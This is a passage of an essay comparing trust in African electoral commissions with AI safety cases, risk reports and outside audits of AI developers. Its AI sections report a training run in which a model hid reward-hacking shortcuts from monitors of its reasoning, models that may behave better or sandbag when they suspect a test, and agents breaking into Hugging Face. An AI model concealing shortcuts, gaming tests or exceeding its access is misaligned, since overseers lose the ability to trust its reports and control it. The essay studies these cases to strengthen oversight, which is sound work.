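| Nigeria 2015 | Card readers often failed to match fingerprints | 31% (2015) | 35% (2017) | 67% |
| Nigeria 2019 | Card readers again | 35% (2017) | 31% (2020) | 56% |
| Nigeria 2023 | Presidential results missing from the portal on election night | 23% (2022) | 16% (2024) | 43% |
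| Kenya, August 2017 | Figures sent without forms; court annulled the result | 38% (2016) | 45% (2021) | 54% |
| Kenya 2022 | Over 99% of scanned forms online | 45% (2021) | 36% (2024) | 56% |

The Ghanaian figures come from *Views on trust in institutions, corruption and elections* (Selormey, 2024) and *Ghanaians want fair and competitive elections, but mistrust the electoral commission* (Asante-Darko, 2024). Most of the Nigerian figures come from *Nigerians want competitive elections but don’t trust the electoral commission* (Afrobarometer, 2023), and the rating of the 2015 election comes from Afrobarometer (2023). For Kenya, the 2016 figure comes from *Kenyans’ support for democracy and rule of law offers hope* (The Monkey Cage, 2017), the 2021 figure from *Kenyan’s attitudes on elections and political parties explained* (University of Nairobi), and the rating of the 2017 election from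 *Most Kenyans support multiparty elections, but fewer trust the electoral commission* (Afrobarometer, 2022). The newest round, from 2024, is in *Africans want elections but don’t trust electoral management bodies* (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026).

Trust fell after Ghana's machines broke down in 2012 and after Nigeria's portal failed in 2023. But in Kenya, trust was higher four years after the annulled 2017 election than before it, and lower after the 2022 election, when the technology worked best. Kenyans rated the two elections almost equally fair. In Nigeria in 2015, European Union observers found that 91% of the card readers did not verify voters consistently, but trust in the commission still rose slightly.

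People can also consider an election fair while distrusting the body that ran it. In 2017, 67% of Nigerians said the 2015 election was largely free and fair, but only 35% trusted INEC, the electoral commission. Neither question was about the equipment, so the answers are at best indirect evidence of what people think of it.

High trust in elections does not mean that they deserve it. In 2024 trust averaged 38% across 37 African countries, higher than in Kenya, Nigeria or Ghana. It was highest in Tanzania, at 79%, but the following year Tanzania held an election with opposition leaders in jail and widespread reports of manipulation and violence.

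### Where Nigeria's 23% came from

Many accounts of Nigeria's 2023 election mention that only 23% of Nigerians trusted INEC. Chatham House's *Nigeria’s election results put disenfranchisement in the spotlight* (2023) cited this figure four days after the vote to argue that INEC should have been especially open about sending results.

The number comes from Afrobarometer's interviews with 1,600 adults in March 2022, eleven months before the election. In the data hosted by the World Bank (2025), 304 people said they trusted INEC "somewhat" and 55 said "a lot", together 22.4% of those interviewed. The published figure is probably slightly higher because Afrobarometer weights its samples to match the population.

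A year after the election, allAfrica reported that, according to the observer group Yiaga Africa, surveys in the aftermath had revealed deep distrust and only 23% trusted INEC. Development Diaries' *Nigeria Election Findings* attributes the 23% to Afrobarometer and compares it with 31% in 2020. Both figures match the March 2022 survey, whose respondents could not have been reacting to a failure in February 2023.

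Afrobarometer's first figure for trust in INEC after the election was 16%, from June and July 2024. In December 2025 Yiaga Africa telephoned 1,500 people, and 45% expressed confidence in INEC, according to Legit.ng's *Yiaga Africa Speaks Ahead of 2027 Polls* (2026). The two polls asked different questions and used different methods. Yiaga Africa asked by phone about INEC's ability to run a credible election, while Afrobarometer interviewed people at home. Without an earlier poll that used Yiaga Africa's method, it is not safe to conclude either that trust fell to 45%, as Legit.ng reported, or that it almost tripled from Afrobarometer's 16%.

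### Why changes in trust are hard to explain

Supporters of losing candidates distrust the electoral commission more than winners' supporters do, whatever equipment it uses. The Monkey Cage's *Kenyans vote again today* (2017) reported that in October 2017 about two-thirds of Kenyatta's supporters trusted the Kenyan commission, compared with fewer than 20% of Raila Odinga's. In Ghana in 2022, half of the ruling party's supporters trusted the commission, but only 23% of opposition supporters did.

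Some of this division exists before anyone votes. Ipsos (2017) asked Kenyans in late July that year whether the Supreme Court could decide a disputed election without bias. Government supporters were almost twice as likely as opposition supporters to think it could, though the court then ruled for the opposition.

Trust in the electoral commission also moves with trust in other institutions, so Kenyans who distrust the commission may simply distrust the state. Afrobarometer's *Across Africa, public trust in key institutions and leaders is weakening* reports that trust in all 11 institutions it tracks has declined since 2011, by 19 points for parliaments and 10 for courts. In Kenya, trust in the president fell from 72% in 2014 to 45% in 2024, according to Afrobarometer's *In Kenya, public trust in institutions and leaders*. In a recent TIFA poll, described in The Star's *TIFA survey shows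 low trust in key public institutions* (2026), net trust (the share who trusted an institution minus the share who distrusted it) was similarly low for the commission (−36), the president (−39) and the police (−40).

Before-and-after comparisons of public trust cannot separate the effect of new equipment from that of new leaders, because electoral commissions often change both at about the same time. Kenya swore in new commissioners in January 2017, after protests against their predecessors and a few months before voters first used the new tablets. Ghana upgraded its machines before the 2016 election and also had a new commission chair.

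The wording of questions matters too. Afrobarometer found that 56% of Kenyans considered the 2022 election largely free and fair. Hubz Media's *Majority of Kenyans Express Deep Distrust in IEBC Ahead of 2027 Elections* reports that when TIFA offered different answer options, 15% said "completely", 49% "only partially" and 25% not at all. A newspaper could fairly report majority support for the election or widespread doubt, depending on the poll.

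A panel study, which interviews the same people before and after an election, would avoid some of these problems. Afrobarometer draws a new sample each time, so it cannot show who changed their mind. An experiment could go further by giving randomly chosen voters a demonstration of the equipment, or a link to their polling station's results form, and comparing their trust with that of other voters. Studies of either kind are hard to find for Kenya, Nigeria or Ghana. Cheeseman and colleagues cite one from the United States in which voters preferred new voting machines because they believed, without evidence, that these were more robust. This suggests that new equipment can reassure people before they know whether it works, but the American voters were not choosing between candidates who accused each other of rigging.

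Ghana came close to such an experiment in 2012, when Golden and colleagues sent observers to randomly chosen polling stations. Surveying voters' trust at stations with and without observers might have shown whether breakdowns reduced it. But the observers might have reassured voters directly, making it hard to isolate the effect of the machines.

### What Ghanaians remembered about 2012

Debrah and colleagues surveyed 500 Ghanaian voters about the technology and interviewed 100 other people, mostly commission staff and party members. Of those surveyed, 92.4% said biometric registration had convinced them that the 2012 election would be free and fair, but 56% did not think the fingerprint checks on polling day had protected the integrity of the voting. It seems that registration raised confidence and the breakdowns then damaged it.

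However, the researchers did this work between February 2016 and July 2017, more than three years after the election. People had to recall how they felt before a crisis whose outcome they now knew, and some answered after the much smoother election of 2016. In one question, the researchers asked why biometric registration was "a major step forward", which assumed that it was. The sample description is also confusing, because 50 interviews at each of 50 polling stations would make 2,500, not 500.

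In Afrobarometer's surveys, trust in the commission fell from 67% in 2008 to 59% in 2012, the year of the new registration. Turnout was about 79% in 2012, close to the 78% recorded in 1996, when Ghana had no biometric equipment, though Debrah and colleagues also take the high 2012 turnout as a sign of confidence in the technology.

### Broken promises

Trust may have fallen because electoral commissions promise too much. If officials say a machine will guarantee an honest election and it then fails, voters may trust those officials less than if they had never bought the machine. Development Diaries reports that Yiaga Africa largely blames the decline in Nigeria on expectations that were not met in 2023.

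The Nigerian figures fit this explanation, but trust was already falling before the portal failed. It dropped by eight points between 2020 and 2022, when INEC was using the portal in state elections without a comparable failure, and by seven points between 2022 and 2024. The share of people who considered the latest election fair also fell, from 56% for 2019 to 43% for 2023. However, a larger share of voters had backed a losing candidate in 2023, when Bola Tinubu won with 37% of the vote, than in 2019, when the winner had more than half.

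Before Kenya's 2017 election, the electoral commission assured the country that the technology would not fail, but it did. An election official told Passanti and Pommerolle that trust in the commission had reached almost 70% before the vote. If that is right, trust had fallen a long way by 2021, when Afrobarometer measured it at 45%. This was still above the 38% recorded in 2016, so the failure did not leave the commission less trusted than before it bought the tablets, or at least not for long.

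Nigeria also shows that trust can collapse without any such promise. Trust there fell from 62% in Afrobarometer's 2000 survey to 12% in its 2003 survey, long before the card readers or the portal were introduced. It later rose from 21% in 2005 to 28% in 2008, although *Public trust in elections* (2023) describes the election between those surveys as mismanaged.

### Rumours that nobody can check

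Cheeseman and colleagues emphasise instead that few people understand digital systems well enough to tell a false accusation from a plausible one. In 2017, Odinga claimed that hackers had produced the results, and this claim spread among Kenyans, about half of whom did not understand how the votes were counted.

This explains why a rumour can survive, but not who believes it. Kenyatta's supporters presumably knew no more about servers than Odinga's did, yet they were more than three times as likely to trust the commission. People who don't understand a system seem to rely on politicians they already support.

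Malephane and colleagues found that, across 37 countries, 63% of people with post-secondary education distrusted their election commission, compared with 50% of those with no formal schooling. This also suggests that confusion is not the main cause of distrust, since one might expect educated people to be less confused. The evidence is weak, because a degree does not teach people how results transmission works and educated people may be more critical of institutions in general.

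Kenya's 2022 election is a better test, because anyone with an internet connection could check the forms. Only 48% of people in a national poll believed that Ruto had won, even though opacity should have mattered less. Perhaps few people looked at the forms. It may also have mattered that four commissioners publicly called the final tally "opaque", an accusation voters heard whether or not they had visited the website. Openness may still have helped in ways the poll would miss, for instance by giving judges evidence to reject false claims.

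### Trust that follows the result

The simplest explanation is that people trust an election if their candidate wins, and that the technology makes little difference. It fits the party divisions in Kenya and Ghana better than the other two explanations.

Losing cannot fully explain distrust, because supporters of the same party react differently to different defeats. After Ghana's 2016 election, 87% of people called the vote largely free and fair. John Mahama had just lost with about 44% of the vote, so most of his voters must have agreed. In 2022, only 51% of opposition supporters said the same about the 2020 election, which Mahama also lost. Winning does not guarantee trust either, since half of the ruling party's supporters distrusted the electoral commission in 2022.

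### Ghana's recovery

Ghana is the best evidence that a commission can recover from a technical failure. Trust in Ghana's commission rose from 37% in 2014 to 54% in 2017, close to its level before the machines broke down. Cheeseman and colleagues attribute much of this recovery to the commission's own improvements and note that neither party complained about the technology in 2016. Debrah and colleagues add that the commission accepted 27 of a reform committee's 29 proposals. It tested the upgraded machines in local elections first, and a new rule let officials verify voters by hand if the fingerprint check failed.

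But trust in other institutions rose too. Selormey gives figures for seven other institutions and groups, including the president, the courts, the police and the army. Trust in them rose by an average of 16 points between 2014 and 2017, almost the same as the commission's 17. Some of that was probably goodwill towards a new president and ruling party, though trust in the army rose by 18 points and the army had not changed hands. Repairs to the fingerprint machines would not explain the army's rise either.

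The same comparison gives a rough estimate of the damage the 2012 election did. Trust in the commission fell by 22 points between 2012 and 2014, while trust in the other seven fell by an average of 12. The commission's extra 10-point fall may reflect the machines, the long court case over the result, or both. Between 2019 and 2022, trust in the commission fell by 20 points and trust in the others by an average of 13. That seven-point gap followed an election in which the machines caused no comparable crisis.

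In Ghana, the losing candidate challenged the result in court after the 2012 and 2020 elections. In 2016, Mahama lost by about nine percentage points and conceded. Three elections are too few to settle the question, but a clear result that the loser accepts may do more for trust than reliable equipment, although reliable equipment gives a loser one less reason to go to court.

By August 2024, trust in Ghana's electoral commission had fallen to 28%, the lowest in 25 years of Afrobarometer surveys. Critics had accused the president of appointing partisan commissioners in 2023, and the opposition alleged that the commission was manipulating the voter register. Four months after the survey, Mahama won clearly and Mahamudu Bawumia conceded early. If trust depends mainly on whether the loser accepts defeat, Afrobarometer's next survey in Ghana should show a recovery similar to the one in 2017.

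## AI safety cases

AI developers have to make the case for their models' safety themselves, because they have no equivalent of a losing candidate whose concession might persuade the public. Since 2025, Anthropic and Google have done so at length, in safety cases and in similar documents called risk reports. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adopts the British defence ministry's definition of a safety case, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

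### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that releasing a chatbot will not make a chemical attack noticeably more likely. The writer splits this into smaller, testable claims and gathers evidence for each, such as test results or records of how staff configured the system. An argument then explains why the evidence supports the claims, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a rule that connects the two. Without the argument, a reader can see that a filter passed a test but not why that result supports the claim about chemical attacks.

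An assumption is something the writer takes as given, for instance that nobody will steal the model and run it without its filter. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, such as testers being less skilled than real attackers. The writer can answer a defeater with more evidence, a better safeguard or a more modest claim.

Suppose a chatbot could help a novice make a nerve agent, and its developer relies on a filter to block requests for that help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches a safety case for such safeguards. Its main claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold. A much shorter version might have four steps, all of which must hold.

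| Step | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Testers tried the methods a novice attacker would use | Interviews with chemists and a list of known tricks for getting past filters | Attackers split the request into many innocent-looking questions |
| The filter blocks those methods | 300 attempts, none successful | Testers gave up sooner than an attacker would |
| The filter in use is the one the testers tried | A log of every change to the settings | A product team switches the filter off for some customers |
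| Staff will notice and fix any new way past the filter within a month | Unannounced drills | An attacker finds a method and tells nobody |

The one-month limit comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, where it is an arbitrary placeholder for the developer's own cautious estimate. A step similar to the third failed in Kenya in 2017, when the tablets' settings on polling day differed from those in testing.

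If all 300 attempts to get past the filter fail, the developer can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1%. At a 1% success rate, testers would still see 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The same rate would produce about 50 successes in 5,000 attempts by real attackers. This estimate assumes that attackers behave like the testers, but a determined attacker learns from each failure.

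### How confidence shrinks

Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each of the four steps, and the steps are independent, so that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. Its confidence that all four hold is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

With ten such steps, it would be about 60%. To be 95% sure of all four steps, the developer would have to be almost 99% sure of each.

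The result does not depend much on whether the steps are independent. Overall confidence would be 95% if the four steps always failed together and 80% if they never did. Independence matters far more when a developer relies on a backup. Two filters that each miss 5% of dangerous requests will together miss only 0.25% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 5% if the same tricks fool both.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows how to look for such weaknesses by listing the defeaters in a safety case for an invented company, RobotCorp. One is that two claims rely on the same testing method rather than on independent evaluations. The list also records a step that the writers withdrew because they had no evidence for it. Some of the other defeaters are still unanswered. The paper treats them as a sign of where the case needs more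 work, not as proof that it will fail. An empty list would be more worrying because it would suggest that nobody had looked for defeaters.

In the chatbot example, 81% confidence means there is a 19% chance that at least one step in the argument is wrong. This is different from the chance of an attack, because the chatbot might do no harm even if a step is wrong, perhaps because nobody tries to misuse it. The 95% figures are also judgments rather than measurements. Multiplying them is useful mainly to show that a long argument needs very strong steps.

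### The Nimrod crash

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. North Sea oil companies began writing them in the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster. The method later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and its best-known failure involved a military aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane over Afghanistan. The plane caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a defence ministry team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod in 2004 and 2005, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser, but did not identify this danger, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

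Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In its summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, *The Nimrod Review* blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork. The review also accuses them of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", so some of those involved were not acting in good faith.

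In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) gave more details of how this happened. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the case, and few knew it existed. Its writers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Officials accepted the finished case during a PowerPoint presentation. He said such safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security.

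Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable". He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also recommended giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. He wanted the documents to be short because, he said, consultants had padded them to justify their invoices. He also said that large diagrams of the argument gave readers unearned confidence.

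### Leveson's objection and the defenders' reply

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, criticised the use of safety cases to approve dangerous systems. Her lecture slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, summarise the objection: "There is always a way to argue that something is safe". People who set out to prove that a system is safe will notice the evidence that supports this and explain away the rest, a habit known as confirmation bias. Leveson instead proposes starting from the ways a system could cause harm and working out which constraints would prevent that harm.

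Haddon-Cave's Nimrod inquiry identified seven factors that contributed to the accident over three decades, including bad design, ignored fuel leaks and budget cuts. The slides also exaggerate in stating that the inquiry placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. The safety case was the best chance to catch a problem that already existed.

Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to develop and enforce the North Sea rules, defended safety cases in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted that confirmation bias was a danger and said this was why Britain and Australia emphasised rigorous challenge by a regulator so heavily. He thought Leveson had paid too little attention to the regulator's role. He also disputed her statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, and could find no source for it.

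Neither of them could show what effect safety cases have on accidents. The North Sea figures that Wilkinson cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after the rules came in, so they can't be used to compare the periods before and after. Major accidents are also too rare to reveal a clear trend. Wilkinson relied instead on a 2003 literature review, which found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. The review found mixed opinions about whether safety culture improved.

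Confirmation bias is the part of Leveson's criticism that other specialists have taken most seriously. Safety case researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider it credible, though they reject some other objections as false, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

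Listing defeaters forces writers to think about how they might be wrong, but they can still choose ones that are easy to rebut. An outside challenger is a stronger remedy if they have the skill and authority to reject the case. The Nimrod's safety case missed the fatal risk even though it had an independent adviser.

### What AI developers have published

Some published AI safety cases concern hypothetical models. Researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), have written templates and worked examples to find out what a good argument would need. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* cites earlier work on whether a model might scheme against its developer or help with a catastrophic cyberattack. These examples help test the method, but they do not show that any particular product is safe.

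Google DeepMind's paper distinguishes two arguments that developers make about misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause a given harm. This argument is simpler, but it no longer holds once models improve enough to cause the harm. The developer then needs to make a control case, arguing that safeguards will prevent it.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might, of their own accord, do something that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". They described the report, which names them and two internal reviewers, as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed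 drafts both with and without the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, and agreed with the conclusion.

Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR reviewed two versions of it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. The review includes a synopsis of the redactions. Outsiders still cannot read what Anthropic removed, but they have some independent evidence that the public version is a fair account.

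METR was much more critical of another Anthropic report from the same month. One section argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and poor framing, and that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument itself had a gap, because AI could greatly speed up research, and so increase the danger, well before automating it completely.

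METR said that, on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. The absence of reports is weaker evidence, since the public might not hear about automation inside a company. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took these into account and still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

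Outside review has not become routine. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had not used its power to request an external review, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The risk report covered events only up to 15 July, and thezvi argued that a month's delay, which would have seemed fine a year earlier, had become quite long.

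METR has also written its own risk assessment, rather than reviewing a developer's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to the report, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

Google's reports have become more detailed. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and help with making weapons, and takes an "exploratory approach" to the risk that a model might pursue goals its developer did not intend. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has separate sections on outside testing and on the key assumptions behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. Stating these assumptions helps readers challenge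 them. The extra detail is useful, but the report's length could also obscure important risks, as Haddon-Cave found with other long documents.

### When a good result is misleading

Much of the evidence about newer models comes from their written reasoning, the text a model produces while working through a problem. Staff and monitoring software can check it for signs that the model is misbehaving. This works only if the model writes down what it is doing, and Google discovered by accident how training can change whether it does.

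*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by rigging the test. Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

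According to a passage from Google's longer report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% refers to how often words related to shortcuts appeared. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, for every 100 the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. Software that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a big improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

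Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that penalising the reasoning caused the drop. The evidence comes from a small run outside any product, so it does not show that Gemini 4 Argon conceals its shortcuts. Google cited the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the problem if Google had not disclosed it.

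Tests can also mislead when models suspect they are being tested, and models sometimes write that they probably are. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, and one that deliberately performs worse will look less capable than it is, which would undermine an inability case. Google's report on Argon discusses both possibilities in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, lists the first among METR's concerns about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Dragan and Popa reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. This result is reassuring to the extent that Argon would behave the same way when it did not suspect a test.

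A developer could count how often a model mentions being in a test, but Google's training run shows that a falling count could mean either that the model suspects tests less often or that it only writes about them less often.

Ghana's 2012 election offers a partial comparison. Fingerprint machines broke down less often at polling stations with an observer, so anyone who visited only those stations would have overestimated the machines' reliability. Researchers could estimate the difference using stations without observers, but an AI developer's tests have no unobserved group. The developer can compare test results with records of real use, if it keeps such records and its promises to customers allow staff to read them.

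The comparison has other limits. People at a Ghanaian polling station could see the observer, whereas a model can detect that it is being tested only from clues in the text. Its detection may be wrong, or it may be right and not change the model's behaviour. Polling stations also vary, so misconduct at one is weak evidence of misconduct at the next. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a hidden tendency in one would be present in all.

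### Who can reject a safety case

The Nimrod safety case made people more likely to rely on an unsafe aircraft, which is what a safety case is meant to prevent. Recent AI reports have done better where their assumptions were published and critics could respond. But METR's reviews also show that critics can accept a developer's conclusion while rejecting its argument. The danger is that the developer will reuse that weak argument for a later model that can actually automate research.

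When a critic finds a serious flaw after release, the developer has to decide what to do with the model. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's argument in May 2026, when Opus 4.6 was already in use. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but revising a report does not make the model safer. It would be better for the developer to state in advance which discoveries would lead it to restrict or withdraw the model, much as a good election law specifies what officials must do when an upload fails.

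An oil company in Britain or Australia must produce a safety case for a regulator to examine before it can operate an offshore platform. Anthropic wrote its pilot report to prepare for its own policy, and METR could criticise the report's argument but not block the model. In 2017 Kenya's Supreme Court could annul an election that could not be verified, but METR had no comparable power over a risk report that reached a plausible conclusion on inadequate evidence.

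A sceptic can find gaps in a published argument without special access. Checking the evidence is harder, because it may include survey answers, internal records and redacted passages that only the developer and its chosen reviewers have seen. Someone with access to the model can repeat some of the tests, though the developer may since have changed the model or its filters.

In 2022, anyone could check Kenya's election results by adding up the signed results forms. A sceptic could not check an AI safety case this way, even with complete access, because the case is mainly about what a model will do in situations that have not happened yet. Test transcripts show only how the model behaved in those tests. Auditors can draw a fair sample of ballots because officials can list every ballot box. Testers cannot draw a fair sample of the requests people will send to a chatbot next year, because no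 such list exists.

A developer could partly make up for this by publishing predictions before release, such as how often attackers will get past a filter, and letting outsiders compare the predictions with what happens. That would work for frequent, minor failures. But most of these reports concern catastrophes, which, like major accidents on oil platforms, are too rare to show whose predictions were right.

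## Audits and outside evaluation of AI developers

A developer writes its own safety case, so outsiders tend to want a second opinion. Auditors and outside evaluators can give one, but the developer usually decides who they are, what they may see and how much they may publish. An accurate audit report can therefore still lead the public to believe something the auditor never checked. When a company exploits this, critics call it audit-washing, a form of legitimacy theatre.

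### How an accurate audit can mislead

A developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and the public seldom hears about the candidates it rejected. An auditor who depends on the developer's fees also has a reason to be lenient. Unpaid evaluators can have other ties to developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants. The disclosure at least lets readers take those ties into account.

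Developers also choose whether to take part. When METR examined the AI agents that four companies use internally, it offered participants a "silent exit". If a company can leave without the public knowing, readers see results only from the companies that stayed, which may be the ones with the least to hide.

The scope of an audit is easy to overlook. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and a customer who hears this may assume that the testers examined the company's safety as a whole. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model miss too much. It notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the problem arose long before any final test. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model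 internally. Others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning the model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do this deeper evaluation itself, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

An audit's criteria matter as much as the auditor's access, since a company with a poor risk assessment can still pass an audit of its paperwork. METR reviewed the substance of Anthropic's February 2026 report and criticised a central claim that rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

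Even a good audit may change nothing if the developer can ignore it. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, but it had no power to make OpenAI close them.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits in one narrow field, software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

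The auditor works out what share of each sex and racial group the software selects, then divides each share by the highest share to get the impact ratio. A ratio below 0.80 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination, according to AI Audits USA, a website about the law.

City guidance lets a software supplier give the auditor data pooled from several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes the guidance for ignoring the difference between a pooled ratio and the ratio for a single position. An invented example shows how large the difference can be.

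| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 130 of 500 (26%) | 154 of 500 (30.8%) | 1.18 |

In each job, the software selects women at 70% of the men's rate. In the pooled data, women seem to do better because most of them applied for the job that was easier to get. The men's pooled impact ratio is 26/30.8, or 0.84, so the audit flags neither group. Every figure in the audit is correct, and an employer could publish it in good faith.

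The city's rules also do not specify how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. Two auditors could examine the same product and so reach different conclusions. The employer's duties under Local Law 144 do not depend on the result. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.50 can publish it and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

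For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 of them (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. This is not a compliance rate, because some of the other employers may not have used such software. The law also gives employers discretion over whether it covers them, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, who concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find the audits or use them.

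The New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In December 2025 it judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had found one problem among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches, AI Audits USA reports. The gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases.

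100 Percent Bronx (2025), a blog that reprinted the Comptroller's newsletter, adds that the city had particular trouble spotting breaches by employers that disclosed nothing. This discourages disclosure, because an employer that publishes an unflattering audit attracts more attention than one that publishes none. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DCI sells these audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

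### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

No comparable law required the access that the largest AI developers began giving outsiders in late 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

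Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). Apollo Research published its own account of the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares the five arrangements. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

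| Arrangement | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Two public reports, with limits on using what employees say |
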